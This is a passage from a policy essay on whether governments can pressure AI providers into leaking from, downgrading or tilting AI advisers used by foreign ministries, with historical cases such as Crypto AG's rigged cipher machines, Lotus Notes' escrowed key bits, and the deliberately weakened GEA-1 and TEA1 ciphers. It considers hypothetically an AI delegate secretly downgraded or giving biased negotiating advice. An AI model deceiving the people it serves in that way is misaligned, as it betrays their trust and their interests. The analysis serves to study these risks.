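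The rule could also affect a ministry that wants to run its own delegate. It requires licences for certain advanced computing equipment sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to four bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. A Singaporean ministry that switched to Kimi K3 to escape American control might still need an American licence for the machines.

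Most congressional activity in late 2026 concerned chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand reporting of AI safety incidents. Neither proposal would give foreign customers a right to notice before they lost access to a model.

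### What a government can obtain from the provider

Officials can trade an export licence for concessions. A company that challenges an order in court usually loses sales until it wins. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and a lawsuit takes 60 days. Even a company certain of winning would lose $600 million, so it would do better to accept any demand that costs less. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon in two courts that spring, but it chose to negotiate with Commerce.

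The new classifier is the best public evidence that export controls can change how a model behaves for foreign customers. A government used its power over exports to get a provider to alter its product, and foreign customers had to accept the result. The change did not tilt the model, because it was public, applied to everyone and dealt with the fault the government had complained about. Fable 5 also notifies users when it blocks a request and passes it to Opus 4.8.

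Officials also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, ending the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more organisations in the United States and abroad.

A government can demand something unrelated to the reason for an export control. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20 per cent. Both companies accepted the arrangement, although critics argued that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licences. A government willing to sell a licence might also consider exchanging one for help with a negotiation, though a tilt is a much more sensitive demand than money.

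Safety measures and compliance can unintentionally make leaks easier. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, it also updated its privacy policy after the June order to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. The provider therefore keeps a ministry's conversations for longer and can more easily tell whose they are.

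### Threatening a customer during talks

The best-known report of such a threat concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's army depended on for communications. In February 2025, when the United States was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to the service. According to the report, the subject came up after President Zelensky rejected an initial proposal from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and again when Zelensky met the American envoy Keith Kellogg.

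Musk, then a senior adviser to Trump, called the report false. In March he wrote that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine or use them as a bargaining chip. The service continued, and the two governments signed a minerals agreement on 30 April.

The Starlink report relies on unnamed sources, and even if it is accurate, nobody can tell how much the threat affected the agreement. The United States also pressured Ukraine more directly. In early March, after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. Maxar, the American satellite company, confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system for sharing its imagery. Washington restored its help about a week later, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed 30-day ceasefire. This much better documented case shows that a government will withdraw a commercial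 information service from a friendly state during talks.

The bargaining model can show when a threat of this kind pays. In the earlier example, withdrawal cut the principal's disagreement value from 30 to 10. Suppose the principal thinks there is a probability p that the home state will cut off the delegate if the talks fail. Its expected disagreement value is then 30 − 20p. Cutting off a customer also costs the home state something, such as lost sales and trust. Call this cost c, so that the home state's own disagreement value falls from 20 to 20 − cp. The principal gets:

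x1 = (100 + (30 − 20p) − (20 − cp))/2 = 55 − (20 − c)p/2

If withdrawal would not hurt the home state and the principal thinks there is an even chance that the threat will be carried out, the principal gets 50, so even a doubtful threat leaves it 5 worse off. If c is 20, the principal gets 55 however seriously it takes the threat, because failure would hurt both sides equally. The threat works only if withdrawal would hurt the customer more than the home state.

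An order like the one in June is therefore a poor way to pressure one small state. Cutting off every foreign user to win a fishing dispute would harm the home state far more than winning would help it, and the island's officials would know that. If a letter named only their ministry, the home state would lose one subscription and some trust. Is-informed letters have often concerned particular customers, and a provider can easily identify a government account. The letter of 26 June also created a list of approved organisations that Lutnick could change "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Such a list would let officials remove one customer without affecting the others.

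A customer always notices a withdrawal, so the home state loses some trust each time and has reason to save withdrawals for important bargains. A private threat damages trust less, particularly if the customer is too embarrassed or too dependent to complain in public.

### What licence conditions could add

The June case showed that the government could deny access to AI models. There is no public evidence that it asked Anthropic to bias its models' advice. A government that wanted to do more than cut off access could try to attach conditions to a licence, since American export licences often specify who may use an item, for what purpose, and what records the seller must keep.

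Ordinary-sounding conditions could do considerable harm when applied to a delegate. The department might require the provider to report which governments use the delegate, or to keep their conversations for inspection, which would make a leak easier. It might also require the model to refuse certain subjects. For example, a ban on helping foreign states evade American sanctions would be easy to defend, but if the provider applied it cautiously, the delegate might refuse to advise a government lawfully negotiating to have those sanctions lifted.

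A licence could also limit a ministry to an older model. If the provider told the ministry, the ministry could adjust or look for another supplier. If the provider did not, the effect would be the same as secretly routing the ministry's requests to a weaker model. The home state could obtain this downgrade more easily than a tilt, because nobody at the provider would have to make the delegate say anything false.

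A condition that required false advice would be much harder to justify. The Export Control Reform Act allows controls for foreign policy reasons as well as national security, so a negotiation could fall within its scope. But the Act regulates what companies export, and an order to deceive a customer would control what the company says, which raises the First Amendment objection again. The provider might also make the condition public. Anthropic announced the June order the day it received it, whereas a company cannot disclose a secret surveillance directive.

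An informal request during a licence application is therefore more likely than a written condition. An official could ask for a small favour while the company waited for a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the department then refused the licence, the company would struggle to prove why. Anthropic's concessions in June suggest that a provider under this pressure will agree to changes it can defend in public, but it could not publicly defend a tilt.

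Spencer Fane recommends contract clauses that would help a buyer when a government applies pressure in writing. The provider would promise to tell the customer about any is-informed letter, and the contract would specify whether a government-ordered change counts as a material change in the service. These clauses would give a ministry a reason to retest its delegate after such a change, but they would not help if the provider had agreed to a favour and wanted to hide it.

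### Whether the pressure drives buyers away

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage customers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology. He cites night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as earlier examples. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar lesson from GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The mere possibility that Washington would deny the service led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on alternatives, even though many European countries were American allies.

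The reaction to the Anthropic order followed this pattern, at least in what people said. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Gomez has a commercial interest in this view, because Cohere would benefit if customers left its American rivals.

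In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees with the European reading, arguing that the order may have been a reasonable or a mistaken response to a security problem but should not be treated as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The public evidence about the government's motive supports him. But a ministry choosing a delegate also has to consider what a later government could do with the same power, as Europe did when it built its own satellite navigation system without waiting for Washington to use GPS against it.

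However, buyers usually take a long time to switch providers. Galileo, the European alternative to GPS, began initial services only in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal. Starlink has also been hard to replace. In April 2025 the head of Eutelsat, its European competitor, said that Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals connecting users in Ukraine, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. The threat of losing customers may restrain a home state that expects to sell delegates for decades, but it does little to protect a ministry whose talks end next month.

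## Crypto AG: cipher machines built to be read

A government has no reason to leave a foreign supplier if it doesn't know the supplier is working against it. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, whose diplomats, soldiers and spies used them to scramble their messages. Many of the machines contained readable ciphers, which looked secure to their users but which American and West German intelligence could break. From 1970, those intelligence services also owned the company.

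Most of the evidence comes from two internal histories, a 96-page account that CIA historians finished in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Journalists from the Washington Post and two European broadcasters obtained both and reported on them in February 2020. The Daily Herald reprinted the Post's article as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists, Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, wrote a more technical account, Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The services that produced the histories considered the operation a triumph, and the journalists published only excerpts. Schneier (2020) pointed out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that experts had long known about the rigged machines and that only the documents were new.

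### Hagelin and Friedman

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish engineer born near Baku, in the Russian Empire. He made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of the M-209, a hand-cranked cipher machine. A typewriter factory in Syracuse, New York, built about 140,000 of them. William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, also came from the Russian Empire. The two men met in 1937 and became lifelong friends.

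After the war most countries used Hagelin's machines, and the Americans could read most of what they sent. But Hagelin was working on a new line, the CX, whose wheels turned irregularly and defeated the existing methods of attack. In January 1950 Friedman offered him $700,000, a monthly consulting fee and help moving his family to the United States if he would sell only machines the Americans could read and let the CIA control sales of the CX.

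Friedman's superiors at the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the forerunner of the NSA, turned the plan down because they did not trust Hagelin. They rejected a revised version in June 1951. Hagelin behaved as though they had accepted, sending them details of his customers and, in 1952, a nearly finished CX machine to examine.

In December 1953 Hagelin met Friedman and the NSA's director, Ralph Canine, and agreed not to sell his best machines to a list of countries that the NSA would supply. He also gave the United States first refusal if he ever sold the company. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) reports that the board that supervised American codebreaking rejected the deal two days later. Some members feared that the list would reveal the NSA's targets. In February 1955 Friedman took an authorised proposal to Zug, and Hagelin accepted it at once.

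Historians disagree about when the arrangement began. The Post dates it to a dinner at a Washington club in 1951, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, dates it to 1953. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that published many of the documents, treats the 1955 proposal as the first agreement to weaken what certain customers received. Nobody signed anything in those years, so no contract can settle the question.

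### Pressure before ownership

Hagelin liked the United States and hoped it would buy from him again, but the Americans could also hurt him. His wartime contract was supposed to keep surplus M-209s off the market, but in 1947 dealers were offering them for $15, and some for as little as $2. Hagelin sold only 54 machines that year. He warned Friedman that the surplus would ruin his business, but Friedman could do little about it. AFSA later used the surplus to keep its hold on Hagelin, who knew that more machines might reach the market if he stopped cooperating. In the draft agreement, AFSA offered him the $700,000 and its "best efforts" to limit surplus sales.

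AFSA also tried a legal order. Hagelin had applied for an American patent on his new mechanism in October 1950. In September 1951, at AFSA's request, officials put the application under a secrecy order and barred him from filing a related one in Sweden, according to a memo from the Office of Communication Security (1952). But Hagelin had already filed in several other countries, where the order had no force. Friedman doubted that the order made sense and warned that the United States could lose a very good friend, according to comments recorded in *Reply from AFSA-02 re SN 188,546* (Lane, 1951). AFSA withdrew its request six months later.

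Hagelin had moved his development work to Switzerland in 1948 partly to avoid this kind of state power. Swedish law let the government take over inventions it needed for defence, according to a draft NSA history. Sweden's intelligence service had also blocked sales he wanted to make to Egypt, Indonesia and Turkey. He later came under the influence of another government, although it had no legal authority over his Swiss company.

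That influence had limits while Hagelin owned the firm. In 1957, with unsold CX machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list. He also considered selling the company to Siemens. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing and paid him to follow it. Crypto Museum gives the price as $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, while the Post gives $855,000 plus $70,000 a year. The CIA also gave the company $10,000 at a time for marketing, to help it win contracts over competitors whose machines the NSA could not read.

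Electronics made Hagelin more dependent on the Americans. His engineers knew how to build gears but had almost no experience with circuits, so the NSA designed the cipher for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460. Hagelin had until then mainly kept his strongest machines from certain countries, but he was now selling machines with ciphers that the NSA had designed to be breakable.

### The purchase

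In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy the company together with the West Germans. Hagelin reported the offer to his CIA contact. When the Germans asked the Americans to join them two years later, the CIA agreed on condition that the French be left out. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs.

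A Liechtenstein law firm hid the sale with shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates and don't require an owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew the CIA was involved. Siemens, which supplied managers and technical advice, was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. NSA specialists visited as consultants from a front company.

The partners often disagreed about targets. The Americans wanted to sell readable machines to almost anyone, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, but the Germans objected to treating allies this way. After a scandal in 1992, the BND decided to leave. The CIA bought its half for about $17 million, became the sole owner on 30 June 1994, and sold off the business in 2018.

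### How a sound-looking cipher can be readable

Electronic cipher machines of this kind turn a message into ones and zeros and add a second stream of ones and zeros to it, one digit at a time, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. The receiver's machine generates the same stream from the same secret key and adds it again, which cancels it out and leaves the message. An eavesdropper sees only the sum, but can recover the message if the stream is predictable.

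If a machine uses the same stretch of key stream, K, for two messages, P and Q, an eavesdropper can remove the key. Adding the intercepted texts, P + K and Q + K, cancels K and leaves P + Q. A codebreaker can then separate the two messages by trying likely words. In the Second World War, German codebreakers could solve M-209 messages in under four hours if they had two in the same key.

Many of the company's electronic machines made their streams with shift registers. A tiny one holds four digits. At each step it outputs the first digit, moves the others along and fills the gap with the sum of two of the digits it held. Start with 1000. If the register adds the first and second digits, the output is

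100010011010111

and then repeats, after 15 steps. If it adds the first and third instead, it produces 100010 and repeats after only six. The two registers differ by one connection, and a customer looking at the outside of the machine could not tell them apart.

Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised in the mid-1960s that a designer could exploit this by choosing a circuit that appeared to produce an endless random stream but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Real machines used much longer registers and combined several of them.

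A long cycle does not make a cipher safe either. Anyone who knows the rule behind the 15-digit stream above and learns four digits in a row can calculate the rest, even though the stream, with eight ones and seven zeros, would pass a simple test for balance. A codebreaker who guesses how a message begins can work out those four digits by adding the guess to the intercepted text. Jenks used a related trick on the mechanical CX-52, lengthening its cycle but making the movement of its wheels predictable to the NSA. Crypto AG advertised the result as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

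In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the firm, found that he could break its main line of machines with 100 characters of known text. The NSA designed a replacement cipher that resisted this attack but that the agency could still break with more computing power. The owners later agreed that the usual statistical tests must not reveal a rigged cipher, and that any flaw a customer found should be one the company could pass off as a mistake.

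The machines did not send the key to anyone, with one known exception, a digital voice encryption device that hid its key at the start of each transmission. The NSA still had to intercept the messages and break them, but the rigging could cut months of work to seconds.

### Different machines for different customers

In 1957 Hagelin was planning machines with several levels of security. According to Friedman's report of that year, which the National Security Archive published, Western countries would get the most secure machines and friendly neutrals such as Finland would get less secure ones. Countries "of doubtful orientation", including Egypt, India and Indonesia, would get the weakest. Secret marks on the instruction books would show which level each book was for.

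The instructions mattered because a careless setting could weaken even a good machine. The National Security Archive thinks customers received different manuals for the CX-52, which would have let the company sell everyone identical hardware and still expose some customers. But according to Crypto Museum, the NSA promised to write misleading manuals in the 1950s and never did, and the two American agencies agreed to rewrite the manuals only in 1963.

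With electronics, the company could put the difference between secure and readable versions in the circuits or chips. It made both versions of each product, and its owners decided who got which. The list of countries allowed the secure version shrank over the years. After Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460 in 1976, each customer received its own new cipher, which was stronger than the old one but which the NSA could still read.

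### What the CIA claimed to read

The CIA history contains these estimates, as Crypto Museum reports them:

| Intercepted traffic | Share the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| All enciphered messages, 1977 | About 57% |
| The same, if the agencies had not controlled Crypto AG | 29% or less |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines, about 1980 | 82% |
| CX-52 machines, about 1980 | 50% |
| Electronic machines the Americans and Germans had influenced, about 1980 | 96% |
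| New machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival | 7% |
| Iranian messages, 1988 | 80–90% |

These are all the agency's own figures, and the second is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. They cover only messages the NSA had intercepted, and a readable message may contain nothing useful. The Daily Herald text adds that at times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign diplomatic and other government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded. The contrast with Gretag is the most informative, because that company competed for the same customers from the same neutral country and its machines remained largely unreadable.

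### Camp David, Tehran and the Falklands

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter hosted Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, for peace talks at Camp David. According to the Post, the NSA monitored Sadat's messages home to Cairo. Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics* describes the traffic as Egypt's exchanges with other Arab states. It quotes the CIA papers' judgment that reading Egypt's correspondence was "priceless", although the papers date the talks to 1979. The intelligence historian Richard Aldrich compared Carter to a poker player who could see all the cards. But Israel is not on Crypto Museum's list of known targets, so Crypto AG's machines may have given Carter access only to Egypt's messages.

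Neither account identifies a concession that Carter obtained because of an intercept. Sadat negotiated in person and could keep his limits in his head, whereas Japan's delegates in 1921 had to receive theirs by cable. Carter was the mediator, so if he learned what Egypt would accept, he could have pushed Sadat towards it or used it to find terms both sides would sign. Egypt may therefore have got worse terms, or a deal that would otherwise have failed.

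The evidence for Iran is more specific. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and 52 of the hostages remained captive until January 1981. Washington negotiated for their release through Algeria. Both Iran and Algeria used Crypto AG machines. Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, recalled that President Carter often called to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest messages, and that the agency could answer about 85 per cent of his questions.

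Inman was defending an operation he had helped to run. His figure measures how often he had an answer, not how much the answers helped, and the crisis still lasted 444 days. The CIA papers nevertheless rank the Algerian messages among the operation's most important benefits. A government that protects its own communications can therefore still be exposed if others can read its mediator's messages.

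The sources disagree about whether the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines during the 1982 Falklands War. The CIA history claims it did, but doesn't describe the intelligence. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help, and the Dutch navy showed the British how to read the machines instead. If Crypto Museum's account is right, the Americans had weakened a cipher that another country could exploit without their agreement.

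### Customers who complained and stayed

Peter Frutiger, the company's head of research, repeatedly strengthened ciphers that customers had found weak. When the Syrians complained about theirs, he repaired it, and the NSA could no longer read their traffic. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, dismissed him in March 1977. The dismissal annoyed the CIA, which thought an angry Frutiger would be more dangerous outside the company. Frutiger said instead in 2020 that he had known about the operation, cooperated with it and left for reasons of conscience.

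Wagner then hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom the NSA considered too bright not to notice that the machines were rigged. She designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not read, and 50 machines using it were already in production before managers noticed. They sold those to banks and put a cipher the NSA could read in the rest. The owners eventually recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as a scientific adviser who knew the secret. He presented the agencies' designs to the company's engineers as his own work and reassured suspicious customers.

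In 1982 Widman had to face the Argentines, who had concluded that their equipment had compromised their communications in the war. He told them that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main cipher machines were unbreakable. The Argentines kept buying from the company.

The most serious crisis came in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. The Post attributes the arrest to suspicions that had grown since 1986, when President Reagan revealed in a speech that his government had read Libyan messages. But the Iranians never mentioned rigged machines, according to Crypto Museum, and the CIA later concluded that they had probably wanted to exchange Bühler for an Iranian arrested in Switzerland. The BND secretly paid $1 million to free him. The company then fired Bühler, who had known nothing about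 the rigging, and he took his suspicions to the press.

At least half a dozen countries then cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Egypt and Italy. Iran started buying again almost immediately.

Customers had reasons to stay. The company usually answered a complaint with a new cipher, which seemed to solve the problem. Alternatives were also hard to judge. Egypt eventually turned to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, over which Western intelligence also had some control. Other governments never got round to replacing their machines. Andreas Linde, the Swedish businessman who bought the company's international business in 2018, dismissed the old allegations as rumours, assuming that so many governments would have tested the machines and left if they had found a problem. If each customer reasoned the same way, the number of customers was not evidence that any of them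 had tested the machines.

The earlier calculation of what a home state could gain from repeated leaks assumed that the first exposure would end the practice, but Crypto AG survived several. If a practice has a four-in-five chance of surviving each exposure, the average number of leaks before it ends rises from 50 to 250. At a gain of 25 per leak, the expected total gain rises from 1,250 to 6,250, minus the value of the customers who leave.

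### What Switzerland knew

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, investigated the affair in 2020. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), judged the CIA history authentic but often imprecise about Switzerland and sometimes wrong.

In 1977, Frutiger told Swiss police that American and German intelligence owned the company and weakened the machines it exported. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. It found that the circuit did not match the user manual but could neither prove nor rule out tampering. A foreign ministry with fewer specialists would have had little chance of settling the question.

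From autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The Swiss service did not stop this, but collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too, and it later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what the company did.

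Almost nobody else in the government learned of this. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company but gave up without finding out who owned it. The intelligence service already knew but did not tell its political leaders. According to the committee, no defence minister learned of the operation before Viola Amherd, who held the post at the time of its inquiry.

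The committee considered the cooperation lawful but thought it was wrong not to have told ministers. Swiss law still allows a foreign intelligence service to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if the Swiss intelligence service takes part.

The committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could inspect the machines and even influence their design, since the company developed and built them in Switzerland. It concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, which meant not relying on a supplier's neutrality as Crypto AG's foreign customers had relied on Switzerland's.

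### Neutrality as evidence

Switzerland's neutrality concerned which wars the country would join, so customers could infer little from it about who owned a Swiss company or whom the owners worked for. Neutrality could even make a company more attractive to a foreign intelligence service, which gains most from owning a supplier trusted by the countries whose messages it wants to read. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation warned that foreign services may seek the cover of a Swiss firm for this reason. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG's ties to the West and never bought from it.

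Gretag shows that a neutral supplier can be independent. The American agencies tried for decades to gain control of it, but its owner refused to sell until the early 1990s. To a buyer, Gretag and Crypto AG would both have looked like respected Swiss manufacturers. They differed in ownership records and private agreements that neither the buyer nor the Swiss police could see. A state that hopes to avoid both superpowers by buying a delegate from a third country has the same problem.

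Crypto AG is weaker evidence about compelled providers, because the Americans gained control through friendship, money, commercial pressure and finally purchase. The one legal order they tried achieved little, so the case does not show that a government could force an unwilling company to betray its customers.

The harm was also limited to leaks. A readable cipher could expose Egypt's instructions, but it could not be used to advise an Egyptian minister on what to concede. The closest thing to a tilt was Widman's work: for about 15 years he gave customers false advice in person about whether they could trust their machines. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he or anyone else at the company told a government how to negotiate.

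## Weakened export ciphers, network equipment and what carries over to AI

The intelligence services behind Crypto AG bought the company so they could keep weakening its machines. Governments have also got companies they did not own to sell weaker products abroad by refusing to let them export stronger ones. The makers often disliked these rules but complied to keep their foreign customers. An AI provider that needs export licences is in a similar position.

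A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 64-bit key has almost 17 million times as many. A weakened cipher's effective length, which reflects how many keys someone who knows the weakness would have to try, is shorter than the nominal length its maker advertises.

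### Lotus Notes

In the mid-1990s American rules generally prohibited the export of encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits, though 40-bit keys were no longer secure enough. In December 1995 a Massachusetts company said it had cracked one in less than eight days on a single $83,000 computer, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, sold Notes, a program that handled email and documents for large organisations. Its foreign customers were telling the company that they no longer considered Notes secure.

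Lotus negotiated a compromise with the NSA, which one of the Notes developers explained in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996). Notes would encrypt each message with a random 64-bit key. The export version would then encrypt 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attach the result to the message. The government could decrypt the 24 bits and search for the other 40, while everyone else had to search for all 64. At the speed of the $83,000 computer, searching for 40 bits would take eight days and searching for 64 would take about 370,000 years.

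Users could not simply strip out the attachment, because the recipient's copy of Notes recalculated what it should contain and would not decrypt the message if the attachment was missing or wrong. Lotus left the keys that prove a sender's identity at full strength, since the export rules limited only the keys that keep messages secret. The deal therefore made it easier for Washington to read foreign messages but not to forge them.

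Lotus announced all this in January 1996. In November 1997 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported it as news, and Metzger (1997) circulated a translation of the story in *RISKS 19.52*. Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and employees of the defence department. The department's head of data security said he had not known about the American key. Lotus could not tell the newspaper which authorities held the key or what rules governed its use. Kaufman (1999) later complained on a mailing list that people kept "revealing" an arrangement that had never been secret. He was right, but the officials who needed to know about it had not seen the announcement.

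The US government had also tried to gain access to domestic messages. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for telecoms equipment that would give federal agencies access to the communications it encrypted. American companies and civil liberties groups campaigned against it, and by 1996 the proposal had effectively failed, according to National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026). Swedish members of parliament had no comparable influence over American export policy.

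### The GEA-1 mobile cipher

GEA-1 protected data sent between phones and base stations over GPRS, the technology that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had it designed in 1998 and kept the design secret. In its published report on the work, ETSI said the cipher should be "generally exportable" and as strong as that condition allowed, but did not specify how strong that was.

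An anonymous source gave the design to a group of academic cryptographers, who reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) that GEA-1's 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of security. GEA-1 combines three shift registers, the same kind of component that Crypto AG used in its electronic machines. Two of them, 31 and 33 bits long, should together have about 2^64 possible starting states, but the way the cipher loads its key restricts them to 2^40. An attacker can therefore try them all and look up the matching state of the third register in a precomputed table. The researchers recovered a key in 25 minutes on a small cluster of computers.

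To test whether this could be an accident, they generated a million random pairs of registers of the same lengths. None lost more than 9 bits in this way, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, by a second group, Amzaleg and Dinur, also describes the weakness as presumably intentional. According to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*, ETSI told a reporter that it had followed export control regulations that limited the cipher's strength.

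Nobody has identified the exact rule, but it may have resembled French regulations of 1998, which exempted ciphers from some licensing requirements if an attacker could find the key in no more than 2^40 tries.

The weakness outlasted the export controls that caused it. ETSI designed a stronger successor about a year later, when governments relaxed those controls, and in 2013 it prohibited phone makers from including GEA-1. But Beierle and colleagues found GEA-1 in all six phones they tested, which dated from 2016 to 2018. On some networks, an attacker who had recorded a conversation encrypted with a stronger cipher could use a fake base station to make the phone reuse the same key with GEA-1, and then recover the key.

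### The TEA1 radio cipher

TETRA is a radio standard that police, armed forces, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI introduced it in 1995 with a family of secret ciphers for different customers. TEA2 is for European emergency services, and TEA3 is for approved emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 is for commercial users and for foreign police and military buyers who cannot get permission to buy a stronger cipher.

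All of these ciphers nominally use 80-bit keys. In 2021 three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, began extracting the ciphers from a Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reports their finding that TEA1 was deliberately weak. It compresses the 80-bit key into a 32-bit register before encrypting anything. This reduces the number of possible keys from about a septillion to 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes.

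Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that shortening the key was a condition of export. A specialist group that included government employees had designed the ciphers. Murgatroyd said his committee's predecessor learned of the shortened key only when it received the finished design. He assumed that 32 bits had been secure enough 25 years earlier. In response to claims like this, Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST* includes a video of the attack running on a consumer laptop from 1998.

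An export rule could explain why the key was short, but not why it was passed off as a longer one. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that a cipher with an openly advertised 32-bit key would also have complied. One of the developers told Crypto Museum that the reduction was clearly visible in the specification. Only companies that had signed a non-disclosure agreement could see that document, so the radio makers knew about the reduction but their customers generally did not. Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments had probably obtained the design by other means, in which case those governments would have known about the weakness before the customers did.

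An earlier hint had appeared where few radio buyers would have read it. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian TETRA radios for Iran, described their encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023).

| Product | Nominal key | Effective key | Who required the weakness | When it became public |
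|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes, export version | 64 bits | 40 bits for the US government, 64 for others | US export rules; the NSA negotiated the terms | At launch in January 1996, though Swedish officials learned of it in late 1997 |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits for anyone who knew the design | European export rules, according to ETSI | 2021, after 23 years |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits for anyone who knew the design | European export rules, according to ETSI | 2023, after about 28 years |

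The usual advice to TETRA users is to add a second layer of encryption between the two radios. In 2025 the Midnight Blue researchers reported that one version of this second layer also had a deliberate weakness, which cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits (WHY2025 (2025)). They think the weakness affects only some users, because makers implemented the encryption differently in radios for different countries, according to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*. A buyer who follows the advice can therefore end up with two weakened layers, if the second falls under the same export rules as the first.

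Through these rules, governments got independent companies to sell foreigners a worse product and, in the case of TEA1, to keep quiet about it for decades. The American compulsion statutes probably could not achieve this. Governments did not have to order anyone to betray a particular customer, because the rules applied to a whole class of buyers and each company could say it was obeying the law. The closest equivalent for AI would be a version of the Lotus deal, in which a provider could export its best delegate if it gave officials a way to read foreign customers' conversations. A general export rule that required bad advice would be much harder to write.

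### Dual EC: influence through a standard

A government can also weaken products by shaping a technical standard that companies adopt voluntarily. The best-known case is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA wrote and the American standards agency, NIST, published in June 2006. Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is.

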